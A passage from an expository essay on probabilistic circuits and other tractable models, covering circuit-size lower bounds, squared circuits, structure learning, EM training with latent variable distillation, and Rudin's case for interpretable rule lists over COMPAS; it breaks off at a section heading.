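$$\sum_{x,\,y} f(x)\,g(y) = \Big(\sum_x f(x)\Big)\Big(\sum_y g(y)\Big).$$

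For a product of 100 factors, each with its own yes-or-no variable, the direct method adds up $2^{100}$ terms. Summing each factor separately and then multiplying the results takes only 100 additions and 99 multiplications. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe applying these steps from the top of the circuit downward until every sum reaches an input node, where it involves only one variable. A single pass up the circuit then gives the answer.

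The split fails if two factors share a variable. For example, the product $x(1-x)$ is zero whether $x$ is 0 or 1, so its sum over both values is zero. But each factor sums to 1 on its own, so the product of their sums is 1. Decomposability rules out such products.

Smoothness prevents a different mistake. Suppose a sum node averages $a(x)$ and $b(x,y)$, and $y$ has two values. Summing over $y$ should count $a(x)$ twice, but the single pass counts it once because that branch has no input node for $y$. Multiplying $a(x)$ by a node that equals 1 for either value of $y$ fixes this, because that node sums to 2 over $y$.

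Martens and Medabalimi prove that this repair works on any circuit and at most squares its size, so smoothness is a fairly mild restriction compared with decomposability. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, a circuit must obey both rules to give correct marginals for every choice of input functions. Even squaring a node's value breaks decomposability, because both factors then contain the same variables.

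Weak decomposability is a milder rule that lets two factors share a binary variable as long as only one form of it, "on" or "off", appears beneath them. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) shows that this makes circuits exponentially smaller for some functions. But a weakly decomposable circuit computes marginals efficiently only if it is also smooth. Any circuit that is both has a fully decomposable equivalent that is at most polynomially larger, so the exponential saving disappears when the circuit must compute marginals efficiently.

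### A random seating plan

Suppose $n$ guests draw numbered seats in turn, and each picks uniformly from the seats still free. A model that generates the sequence one guest at a time has an easy task. It keeps a list of the seats already taken and gives the others equal probability, so every complete seating has probability

$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{n-1} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{1} = \frac{1}{n!}.$$

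An HMM that processes the guests in the same order must store the set of taken seats in its latent state. The first half of the guests affects the second half's seating only by determining which seats remain, so the two halves have $\log_2 \binom{n}{n/2}$ bits of mutual information. The HMM therefore needs at least $\binom{n}{n/2}$ latent states, which is 184,756 for 20 guests and about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ for 50.

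A circuit can group the guests in any way, so it needs a different argument. Suppose a smooth, decomposable circuit represents the distribution exactly. Its input nodes test whether guest $i$ has seat $j$. Now replace each test with a number $a_{ij}$. Multiplied out, the circuit is a sum of products that each contain exactly one test per guest, so its output becomes

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\; a_{1,\sigma(1)}\,a_{2,\sigma(2)}\cdots a_{n,\sigma(n)},$$

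where $\sigma$ runs over all seatings. The sum is the permanent of the matrix of numbers $a_{ij}$. It has the same terms as the determinant, but all with plus signs: for a two-by-two matrix the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$.

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if guest $i$ would accept seat $j$ and 0 otherwise. The permanent then counts the seatings that every guest would accept, and the output is the probability that the draw produces one of them. If the first of three guests accepts seats 1 and 2, the second accepts 2 and 3, and the third accepts 1 and 3, two of the six seatings work and the probability is 1/3. Leslie Valiant proved that counting these seatings is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

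Simpler questions about the seating can be answered without a circuit. For example, the chance that two particular guests get seats 5 and 8, respectively, is $1/(n(n-1))$. But a smooth, decomposable circuit that answers such questions can also compute the probability that a draw pleases everyone, in a single pass of the same length. A small circuit for this distribution would therefore also solve a hard problem.

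If all the weights are non-negative, one can prove directly that no small circuit exists. Martens and Medabalimi show how to rewrite a circuit of size $s$ as a sum of at most $s^2$ terms. Each term is a product of two non-negative factors, one covering between a third and two thirds of the guests and the other covering the rest. Since nothing can cancel, every term must be zero whenever two guests have the same seat. A useful term must therefore confine its first group of $k$ guests to one fixed set of $k$ seats and the other guests to the remaining seats. Such a term covers only $k!(n-k)!$ of the $n!$ seatings, or one in $\binom{n}{k}$. It follows that

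$$s^2 \ge \binom{n}{n/3},$$

which for 60 guests means at least 64 million nodes.

Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir had already proved a sharper bound in 1982. Computing a permanent without subtraction takes at least $n(2^{n-1}-1)$ multiplications, or about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ for 60 guests. Adding one guest at a time and storing one partial result for each possible set of taken seats uses exactly this number, so no larger lower bound is possible.

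Negative weights might have let a small circuit represent the random seating, because subtraction allows terms to cancel. Gaussian elimination uses such cancellation to compute determinants quickly, and until recently nobody could rule out a similar shortcut for permanents. Earlier in 2026, Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was enthusiastic about a new lower bound of order $n^2 \log\log n$, which is only slightly more than the number of entries in the matrix. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute with additions and multiplications, using constants of either sign. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Therefore, no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, and no smooth, decomposable circuit of polynomial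 size can represent the random seating, even with negative weights.

Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP*, on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size of $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With the unknown constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound is about 3 million for $n = 1{,}000$, compared with $n^2 = 1$ million. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, approximating the permanent doesn't avoid the bound. But the result applies only to circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow points out that it does not imply the corresponding statement for ordinary logic circuits, so it does not rule out some other kind of tractable model.

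For probabilistic circuits, it fills a gap that de Colnet and Mengel noted in 2021. They described proving strong lower bounds for decomposable circuits with negative constants as a well-known open problem, and the best lower bound at the time was nearly quadratic.

### When every question is cheap but the circuit is still large

The seating example is arguably an unfair test of circuits, because passing it would require them to solve a hard counting problem. Martens and Medabalimi therefore looked for a distribution whose marginals are all easy to compute but which no small circuit can represent. According to them, Poon and Domingos had speculated that none exists.

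They found one in spanning trees. Given $m$ towns, a spanning tree is a set of roads that connects them all without forming a loop. Four towns have six possible roads and 16 spanning trees. The distribution gives every tree the same probability and has one yes-or-no variable per possible road. A marginal probability is the fraction of trees that include certain roads and avoid others. A classical theorem expresses the number of such trees as a determinant, which can be computed in time of order $n^{1.19}$ for $n$ possible roads.

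Yet a smooth, decomposable circuit with non-negative weights needs more than $2^{m/30240}$ nodes. The proof again splits the circuit into products of two factors. For each product, at least $m^3/60$ triangles of roads have two sides in one factor and the third in the other, so neither factor depends on the whole triangle. The product must give zero probability to every set of roads containing such a triangle, so one factor must be zero whenever its own part of the triangle is present, which also excludes many valid trees. With so many triangles, each product can cover only a tiny share of the trees.

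The bound grows exponentially but is weak for problems of ordinary size, since it reaches 1,024 nodes only at 302,400 towns. Martens and Medabalimi expect a tighter analysis to improve the constant substantially. The result also holds for circuits that converge to the distribution, but it does not cover circuits that only approximate it to within a fixed error.

*Continuous Noisy-Loop Models* (Le, 2026) does allow a fixed error. In its model, each crossing on a square grid of streets has a hidden coin, heads or tails. A sensor on each of the $d$ streets gives a noisy reading of whether the coins at the street's two ends match. Around a single block, any three readings are independent, but together they help predict the fourth, because the number of mismatches around a loop is always even. In a model that uses only pairs of readings, the sensors would appear unrelated.

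If the grid and each sensor's individual distribution are known, and the sensors are reasonably reliable, a learning algorithm can recover the joint distribution in polynomial time. A determinant then answers exact queries in about $d^{3/2}$ operations. But non-negative decomposable circuits need on the order of $e^{c\sqrt{d}}$ nodes for some constant $c$. The exponent grows in proportion to the width of the grid, as it does when one removes the variables one at a time. The determinant avoids this exponential growth because its terms can cancel.

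The bound applies at any fixed total-variation distance below 1, the worst possible value. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Le also calculates the loss for polynomial-size circuits whose input nodes each cover only a few sensors. Their excess negative log-likelihood is of order $d/\log d$, so the loss per sensor shrinks only as $1/\log d$ as the grid grows.

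Leland and Choi show that approximating arbitrary distributions is NP-hard for any model with tractable marginals, not only for circuits. Their proof starts with a logical formula $f$ and adds a switch variable $Y$. They take the uniform distribution over all settings where $Y$ is on and $f$ is satisfied, plus a single setting where $Y$ is off and all other variables are on. If $f$ has no solution, $Y$ is never on. If $f$ has $k$ solutions, $Y$ is on with probability $k/(k+1)$, which is at least 1/2. One could therefore determine whether $f$ has a solution from the marginal probability of $Y$ in any model within total-variation distance 1/4 of this distribution.

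A network that generates samples would face the same difficulty, because anyone who could sample quickly from the same distribution would soon see whether $Y$ ever came on. The difficulty therefore does not put circuits at a disadvantage to networks. The seating plan and the sensor grid are better evidence for the view, because both distributions are easy to sample and only the circuits have to be large.

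A small total-variation distance is also a weak guarantee. Leland and Choi construct approximations that are arbitrarily close by this measure but have arbitrarily large relative errors on some events. An approximate circuit could be close to the target distribution overall and still be useless for estimating the risk of a rare accident.

This failure can also be hard to see in likelihood scores. Suppose a circuit assigns each of 60 guests a seat at random, without enforcing the seating rule. Its score is only about 1.4 bits per guest worse than the true distribution's, but just one in about $6 \times 10^{24}$ of its seatings would be valid. Martens and Medabalimi leave open whether natural distributions resemble their spanning trees. Rules against using the same item twice are common in timetables and card games, but how much they matter for text and images is an empirical question.

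### Negative weights and squared circuits

Circuits usually have non-negative weights because a probability can't be negative. Squaring the output is another way to guarantee this. A squared circuit computes a real number $f(x)$, which may be negative, and defines

$$p(x) = \frac{f(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} f(x')^2}.$$

Suppose two people draw numbers $x$ and $y$ from 1 to $N$, and the probability of a pair is proportional to $(x - y)^2$. The function $f(x,y) = x - y$ needs only two products, with weights $+1$ and $-1$.

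A non-negative circuit has to rule out equal numbers without any cancellation, so none of its products can allow the same number for both people. We can label each number by the products that allow it for the first person. Any two different numbers need different labels, because otherwise no product could allow them as a pair. With $r$ products there are only $2^r$ labels, so $r$ must be at least $\log_2 N$. For a million numbers, that is at least 20 products instead of two. With many variables the gap can be exponential, according to a 2024 theorem by Loconte and colleagues, restated in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025).

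The price is in the denominator, which requires the circuit for $f^2$. Squaring a sum node multiplies every input by every other:

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, f_i f_j.$$

Squaring a node with 1,000 inputs produces a million terms, and in general a circuit of size $|C|$ grows to order $|C|^2$. The squared circuit also has to remain decomposable. If $f_i = g_i h_i$ and $f_j = g_j h_j$, their product is $(g_i g_j)(h_i h_j)$, but these two factors share no variables only if $f_i$ and $f_j$ split the variables the same way. Squared circuits are therefore normally structured-decomposable. Zhang, Arenas and colleagues note that multiplying circuits with different structures is #P-hard in general, though they found a special class for which it is feasible.

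De Colnet and Mengel show that structured decomposability has a cost of its own, which negative weights cannot remove. They consider a network of yes-or-no variables joined by edges, and a function that doubles for each edge with at least one end on. Suppose a single edge crosses the split between two groups of variables. The function's values then form the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

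The matrix for a single edge across the split has rank 2, so no single product of a row factor and a column factor can reproduce it. With $k$ separate edges across the split, the rank is at least $2^k$. Each product in the circuit adds at most 1 to the rank, whatever the sign of its weight, so the circuit needs at least $2^k$ products. In a sufficiently well-connected network, the number of such edges across every balanced split is proportional to the number of variables. A circuit without the structural restriction can compute the function in polynomial size.

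The same argument shows that squaring an HMM does not reduce the number of latent states it needs for the ten repeated tokens. $f$ must be zero whenever the two passages differ and nonzero whenever they match, so the only nonzero entries in its table are the roughly $2^{156}$ on the diagonal. The table's rank is therefore about $2^{156}$, and the model needs at least that many latent states.

Squared circuits can even be exponentially larger than non-negative ones. Wang and Van den Broeck use a distribution whose probabilities are proportional to 1 plus the integer that a string of bits encodes. For three bits the function is $1 + x_0 + 2x_1 + 4x_2$, and in general a non-negative circuit needs only about one term per bit. A squared circuit has to produce the square roots of all those integers, including $\sqrt{2}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, and with structured decomposability its size is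 exponential in the number of bits.

Wang and Van den Broeck combine the two designs in Inception circuits, which add up several squares. An Inception circuit with only one square is a squared circuit, and one whose squares each contain only one term is equivalent to a non-negative circuit. Inception circuits also allow complex weights. They can represent some distributions exponentially more compactly than either design alone, while exact inference still takes time of order $|C|^2$. In tests on tables and images, including reduced versions of the ImageNet photographs, they could outperform both simpler designs at equal computing time.

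Squared and Inception circuits don't make the random seating compact. Expanding one of polynomial size gives an ordinary circuit of polynomial size that may have negative weights, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP rules out such a circuit for the random seating. Complex weights don't help, since a circuit can handle each complex number as two real ones. The question remains open for the sensor grid, because Le's lower bounds do not cover squared circuits.

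## The view that learning, not capacity, is the limit

The lower bounds for trees and circuits apply to the best model of a given size, which training may never find. On this view, large structured models could fit text and images much better than they do now with better learning methods. In *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, Liu, Shao and Van den Broeck (2026) point out that finding a good structure is provably hard, and that fitting the parameters of a given structure has also been hard in practice.

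### Searching for a structure

A Bayesian network can have no arrow between two variables or an arrow in either direction. Three variables form three pairs, so there are $3^3 = 27$ possible graphs. Two of these are cycles, which a Bayesian network may not contain, leaving 25. Ten variables have about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ acyclic graphs, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 130 years. In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count more than $10^{12}$ graphs for ten variables even after treating those that differ only in their variables' names as the same.

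Exact algorithms can find the best network without scoring every graph because the usual scores are sums with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable's parents. They find the best network for each small set of variables and build up to larger sets. There are 1,024 sets for ten variables, about a billion for 30 and about $10^{30}$ for 100. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the best-scoring network is NP-hard even when each variable can have at most two parents.

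Limiting the number of parents per variable still saves a lot of computation. With 100 variables, each has $2^{99}$ possible sets of parents, but only 4,951 with at most two members. Bayesian learners, which estimate how probable each graph is instead of picking one, often restrict the candidate parents for the same reason. *How to Marginalize in Causal Structure Learning?* (2025) uses probabilistic circuits to compute the necessary sums without this restriction.

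Tree-shaped networks are an exception, because the best one is easy to find. Ten variables can form 100 million trees, but a method that Chow and Liu published in 1968 finds the best one from the mutual information of the 45 pairs. It adds the strongest links first and skips any that would close a loop. Hidden Chow-Liu trees (HCLTs), a common type of circuit, give each observed variable its own hidden variable and link the hidden variables in the shape of this best tree. The designer then chooses only the number of hidden states.

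Methods that search more widely for a circuit's structure are mostly greedy. LearnSPN, the standard one for tables, alternates between splitting the variables into groups that appear independent, which creates a product node, and splitting the records into clusters, which creates a sum node. Suppose it receives records of three switches, where the third is on when exactly one of the other two is. Any two of the switches are independent, so a version that tests only pairs for independence puts each switch in its own factor and never revisits the decision. The resulting circuit needs 3 bits to encode each record, while a sum of four products would need only 2.

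Ghandi, Quost and de Campos (2024), in *Soft Learning Probabilistic Circuits*, point out that LearnSPN also sends each record to exactly one cluster, although the finished circuit lets several clusters share a record. Their variant lets clusters share records during learning too, and often reaches a better likelihood. Ju (2026), in *SymCircuit*, replaces the greedy search with a Transformer that writes a circuit piece by piece. Reinforcement learning trains the Transformer to write circuits that fit the data, and a grammar ensures that each circuit is valid. By restricting the training updates to the structural decisions, Ju cut the number of samples needed by more than a factor of ten on one dataset, a survey of long-term care with only 16 yes-or-no variables.

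For world models, Da Costa and colleagues avoid most of the search by fixing the general architecture and setting only four kinds of depth, such as the number of levels in the hierarchy. They still say the core unsolved challenge is learning structure and parameters together at scale, because methods that grow both step by step have worked only on a limited scale.

### Provably optimal trees and rule lists

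Suppose a decision tree tests four of 20 yes-or-no features before each prediction. There are about $5 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose its 15 tests. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-complete, and standard programs pick one test at a time.

Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) is a program that finds the best tree and proves that no other tree is better. It minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each leaf. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1% of all the records to be worth adding. The program can therefore skip splitting any leaf that gets fewer than 1% of all the records wrong, because even a perfect split would correct too few. It can also discard a half-built tree, along with every tree that extends it, once its unavoidable errors and penalties exceed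 the total for the best complete tree found so far. Different trees often lead to the same subset of records, and the program solves each subset only once.

Rule lists allow a similar search. The number of possible lists also grows quickly because the order of the rules matters. With 100 candidate rules, there are about 9 billion possible lists of five and $6 \times 10^{19}$ lists of ten. CORELS, a program that Elaine Angelino and colleagues presented in 2017, finds provably optimal lists for tables of categorical data by discarding all the lists that begin with the same bad rules at once.

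These guarantees hold only for the yes-or-no questions given to the program. GOSDT can't use raw measurements, so someone must first choose cut-offs for each one, and each cut-off becomes a question. A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 values with 255 possible cut-offs each, or 783,360 questions, and a tree with 15 tests could combine them in about $10^{88}$ ways. Exact search is therefore practical for small trees on tables but not on raw pixels.

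Billa and colleagues included GOSDT in their comparison of interpretable models on real tabular data. They describe its trees as smaller than greedily grown ones, with competitive accuracy, and found that methods that explicitly optimize for sparsity take much longer to train. For trees on tabular data, then, greedy learning seems to increase size more than it reduces accuracy. Smaller trees are easier to read, but this is weak evidence that better search would close a large gap in accuracy.

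### Smooth versions of graph search

Continuous relaxations turn the choice among graphs into an adjustment of numbers. In the linear case, a table $W$ holds the strength of every possible arrow, and zero means that the arrow is absent. The program minimizes the squared error in predicting each variable from its parents, subject to a smooth condition that rules out cycles. In 2018 Xun Zheng and colleagues proposed NOTEARS, which uses the condition

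$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0.$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, $W \circ W$ is the table of squared strengths, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. The exponential of a table is a weighted sum of its powers, and the diagonal of the $k$-th power is nonzero only if the graph contains a loop of $k$ steps. For two variables with arrows of strength $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, $h$ equals $a^2b^2$ plus smaller positive terms, so it is zero only if one arrow is absent. Because $h$ changes smoothly, ordinary gradient methods can reduce it to zero while they fit the data, but they can still stop at a graph that is only locally optimal.

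NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs more accurately than older methods, but the variances of the simulated variables were a clue to the direction of the arrows. Suppose $x$ has variance 1, and $y$ is $x$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so $y$ has variance 2. With an arrow from $x$ to $y$, the squared error is 1 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, it is 2 for $y$ and 0.5 for $x$, a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS picks the correct direction. If we record $y$ in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.5. The correct arrow then has a total error of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ and the reversed one $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so NOTEARS picks the wrong direction.

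In the simulations, noise was added to each variable on top of the input from its parents, so variance tended to grow along the arrows. Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simple baseline did about as well as the new methods by sorting the variables by variance and fitting regressions in that order. When they rescaled all the variables to the same variance, the accuracy of both fell sharply. The relaxation makes graph search faster, but those early results are poor evidence that it finds the right graph in real data, where variance depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

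Neural networks mostly avoid this search. The designer fixes the number of layers and their width, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. A connection that doesn't help can fade toward zero and grow again later. A decision tree doesn't allow such gradual changes. If the test at the top changes from "over 75?" to "more than two admissions?", different patients reach each branch, and every test below may become useless.

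### Larger circuits that stopped improving

In *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (2022), Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck found that circuits with a fixed layout, such as HCLTs, did not keep improving with size as networks do, even though they also need no structure search. GPU software had made it possible to train circuits with over 100 million parameters, but the scores leveled off almost immediately as the circuits grew. A larger circuit of the same design can represent everything a smaller one can, so they concluded that the training methods were failing to use the extra capacity.

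The usual training method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between computing how probable each latent state is for each training example under the current parameters and refitting the parameters as if those probabilities were observed counts. If each round uses the whole dataset, the likelihood of the training data never falls, but it can stop rising well below its maximum.

Suppose nobody has recorded who has flu in the clinic where 20% of patients have it, and EM starts with two equally common latent states, each with a 26% chance of fever and a 32% chance of cough. EM then assigns every patient equally to both states, so refitting returns the same numbers. The model's estimate of the chance of fever and cough together stays at 8% instead of 16%, though the same circuit could represent the correct figure with different parameters. Random starting values avoid an exact tie, but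 with hundreds of latent states at each of many hidden variables, training can still get stuck at a mediocre solution in many ways.

If the latent states were known, fitting would only require counting. Suppose state 7 occurs at position 29 in 1,000 training passages, and state 3 follows it in 250 of them. The best estimate of that transition probability is then 0.25. Deterministic circuits allow this kind of fitting because each example follows only one branch at each sum node. But Leland and Choi proved that requiring determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger. Latent variable distillation makes the circuit deterministic only during the first part of training, by using a neural network to assign the latent states.

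Liu and colleagues tested the method on HMMs trained on WikiText-2, which has about 2 million tokens from Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 33,278. They cut the text into overlapping passages of 32 tokens and gave the HMM separate probability tables for each position. To assign the latent state at position 30, they ran every passage through BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, and took its embedding of the last three tokens. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a piece of text, and texts used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. They then used k-means, which groups points around $h$ centers, to sort the embeddings into $h$ clusters, one per latent state. A passage's cluster number became its latent state at position 30. They repeated this for the other 31 positions.

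Every training passage $x$ now had an assigned sequence of states $z$, and counting gave the parameters that maximize the joint probability $p(x,z)$. The likelihood that matters is $p(x)$, which sums over all possible state sequences. One term of that sum can't exceed the total, so

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_{z'} p(x, z') \;\ge\; \log p(x, z).$$

Maximizing the right-hand side therefore raises a lower bound on the likelihood. Finally, they dropped the assigned states and fine-tuned the HMM by EM on the text alone, so it could depart from BERT's clusters where other states fit better.

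They trained HMMs with 128, 256, 512, 750, 1,024 and 1,250 latent states, from both distilled and random starting values. As they added states, perplexity on held-out text soon stopped improving for the randomly started models but kept falling for the distilled ones. They made enough passes through the data for every model to converge, so it is unlikely that the larger models just needed more training.

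The method also worked on images, where the neural model was a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. Liu and colleagues clustered its features for each patch and trained a separate small circuit for every cluster. On 32-by-32 ImageNet photographs, a distilled circuit with about 25 million parameters outperformed an EM-trained HCLT with about 400 million. Each patch passes only through the small circuit for its cluster, so training also takes less compute. Training a circuit with 500 million parameters took 10 hours on one GPU, compared with more than a day for ordinary training.

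### Better training without a teacher

Distillation relies on a network to find the latent states. Improving EM itself tests more directly whether training is the problem, because the circuit and the data stay the same.

Full-batch EM reads the entire dataset before it changes a single parameter, which is impractical for large datasets. *Einsum Networks* (2020) describes a version that updates after each small batch. If $\theta$ is a weight and $r$ is the value that the batch alone would suggest, the new weight is

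$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\, r,$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is the same throughout the circuit. This usually learns faster, but an update can lower the likelihood of the training data as a whole. In their 2026 work, Liu and colleagues found that such methods generally end with a worse likelihood than full-batch EM, and they traced the problem to overfitting on each batch. Late in training, an update on one batch raised that batch's likelihood but lowered that of earlier batches.

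Liu and Van den Broeck (2025) explain the cause in the first version of their paper. A full-batch EM step can be seen as a compromise between raising the likelihood and keeping the model's distribution close to the current one. Gradient methods such as Adam, the standard optimizer for networks, instead limit how far the parameters move, and a small change in a parameter can still change the distribution a lot. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.50 hardly matters, but adding it to a weight of 0.001 makes a rare event 11 times as likely.

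Their new rule, later named anemone, penalizes changes to the distribution more heavily, because a small batch is weaker evidence than the full dataset. For a single example, the new weight is proportional to

$$\theta + \alpha\, \frac{q(n)}{p(n)}\, r,$$

where $p(n)$ is the probability that the model uses sum node $n$ at all, and $q(n)$ is the same probability given the example. A node that has little to do with an example therefore barely changes.

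Liu and Van den Broeck illustrate this with a mixture of two bell curves and a data point under the left one. The ratio $q/p$ is 1.9996 for the left node and 0.0004 for the right. Suppose each node weights its two inputs equally, the data point is nine times as likely under the first input as under the second, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The older rule raises the first weight to 0.54 at both nodes. The new rule raises it to about 0.57 at the left node and leaves it at 0.50 at the right, where the data point is almost irrelevant.

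They compared the methods on an HCLT with 512 latent states, trained on 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs. All the EM methods beat Adam, and the new rule reached a higher likelihood than both full-batch EM and the older mini-batch version. Liu and colleagues later reported faster convergence and better final scores on language, images and DNA. In these comparisons, a better optimizer produced better parameters without a neural teacher, so the older methods had left some capacity unused.

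The quality of a trained model also depends on its starting parameter values, which would not happen if training reliably found the best parameters. Shao and Liu found that measurements early in training can identify promising starting values. Choosing starting values this way improved the final HMMs and HCLTs at every latent size they tested, though adding latent states still brought diminishing gains.

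Some of the shortfall comes from overfitting, which better optimization of the training likelihood would not fix. In *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) look for flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. They measure sharpness by summing the loss function's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. This usually takes too much computation for a deep network, but a circuit's structure makes it efficient. Adding the measure as a penalty still leaves simple EM updates, and it consistently improved performance on new data.

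Speed used to be another obstacle. GPUs are very efficient at large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a network layer, but the nodes of a circuit can connect in irregular patterns. Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, profiled a circuit with about 150 million edges and found that its sum layers took more than 50 times as long as its product layers. Most product nodes fed 256 sum nodes, and the GPU kept reloading the same values from memory. Their software, PyJuice, processes nodes in blocks, so it loads each value far less often and can do much of the work as matrix multiplication.

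For an HMM with 1.17 billion edges, PyJuice took 40 seconds to go through 60,000 training samples, while the older library Dynamax took 4,040. PyJuice also trained a circuit with 2 billion edges on a single consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for two of the three older systems tested. Faster software lets researchers try more starting values, larger models and better update rules, but it doesn't remove the plateau that Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck found, since their models had already converged.

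### What a neural teacher proves

A distilled HMM consists of ordinary transition and token probabilities and contains no part of BERT. EM could in principle have reached the same parameters from a random start. These parameters gave better predictions than the ones EM did reach, so the randomly started models were not predicting as well as their form allows.

But the WikiText-2 test does not isolate the optimizer. BERT's training text contained about 3.3 billion words, including English Wikipedia, the source of WikiText-2. The clusters may therefore have given the HMM information about English that was missing from its own 2 million tokens. The largest HMM also had about 41.6 million token probabilities to estimate at each position, roughly 20 for every token in the dataset, so the randomly started models may have fit the training text well but generalized badly. In that case, the teacher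 helped more by grouping rare words sensibly than by helping the HMM escape poor solutions.

The image experiments avoid the problem of outside data because Liu and colleagues trained each masked autoencoder on the same dataset as the circuit. However, the distilled circuits divided images into patches and the HCLTs used for comparison did not, so some of the gain may come from this difference in structure. The distilled circuits trailed networks by more on CIFAR, a smaller collection of photographs. Liu and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, since each patch trains only the circuit for its own cluster.

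Together with the results for anemone, these experiments make a good case that ordinary training misses better parameters. They also show that the best-known remedy depends heavily on networks. The HMM could store a useful division of text into 1,250 states, but a Transformer had to find one. Networks can also fail to find parameters that exist, as they do when trained by gradient descent on large parities. But on text and images, networks trained this way learn useful features on their own, and the distilled circuits relied on those features.

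Better training also can't increase the amount of information a latent state can carry. In an HMM with 1,250 states, the limit is about 10.3 bits, and even a perfectly trained model would have to summarize the previous 31 tokens within it.

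## The view that on much real data no accuracy is lost

Structured models fall behind on text and images, but courts, banks and hospitals often make decisions from tables with a few dozen columns, such as age, income and past admissions. Some researchers argue that a readable model can usually be as accurate as a black box on such data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she calls it a myth that a model must be less readable to be more accurate. Her claim mainly concerns data whose columns are already meaningful. She adds that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

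### Explanations added afterwards

Many organizations keep the black box and train a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can be wrong about how the black box made them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can give similar scores to one that uses only those two factors. Rudin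 thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

She also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network computed from them.

### Three rules against 130 factors

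COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors and gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Rudin compares it with a rule list that CORELS, the program for finding provably optimal lists, learned in under a minute from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
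3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offenses does not fit the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts an arrest. A 30-year-old with one prior offense fits none of the first three rules, so it predicts no arrest. A reader can also see that the list, oddly, predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offenses but an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with the same record. A judge who sees this can discount the prediction, but COMPAS does not give judges that opportunity.

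Angelino and colleagues compared the accuracy of rule lists and COMPAS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They divided the records into ten parts, and for each part they tested a rule list learned from the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between tests (standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points).

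Both methods were wrong about a third of the time. The rule lists had the advantage of training on records from the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm. The cut-off at 5 also discards most of the detail in COMPAS's scores. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against buying a secret formula than against using deep networks. She also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about as accurately as readable ones, and these are more relevant to deep networks.

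The short rule list has the practical advantage of leaving fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks enter 1% of items incorrectly, a form with 130 items has at least one mistake with probability $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. For the three items in the rule list, the probability is about 3%. But even though the rule list is readable, it had much higher true and false positive rates for Black people than for white people, as did the other method.

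### Why a simple model is likely to exist

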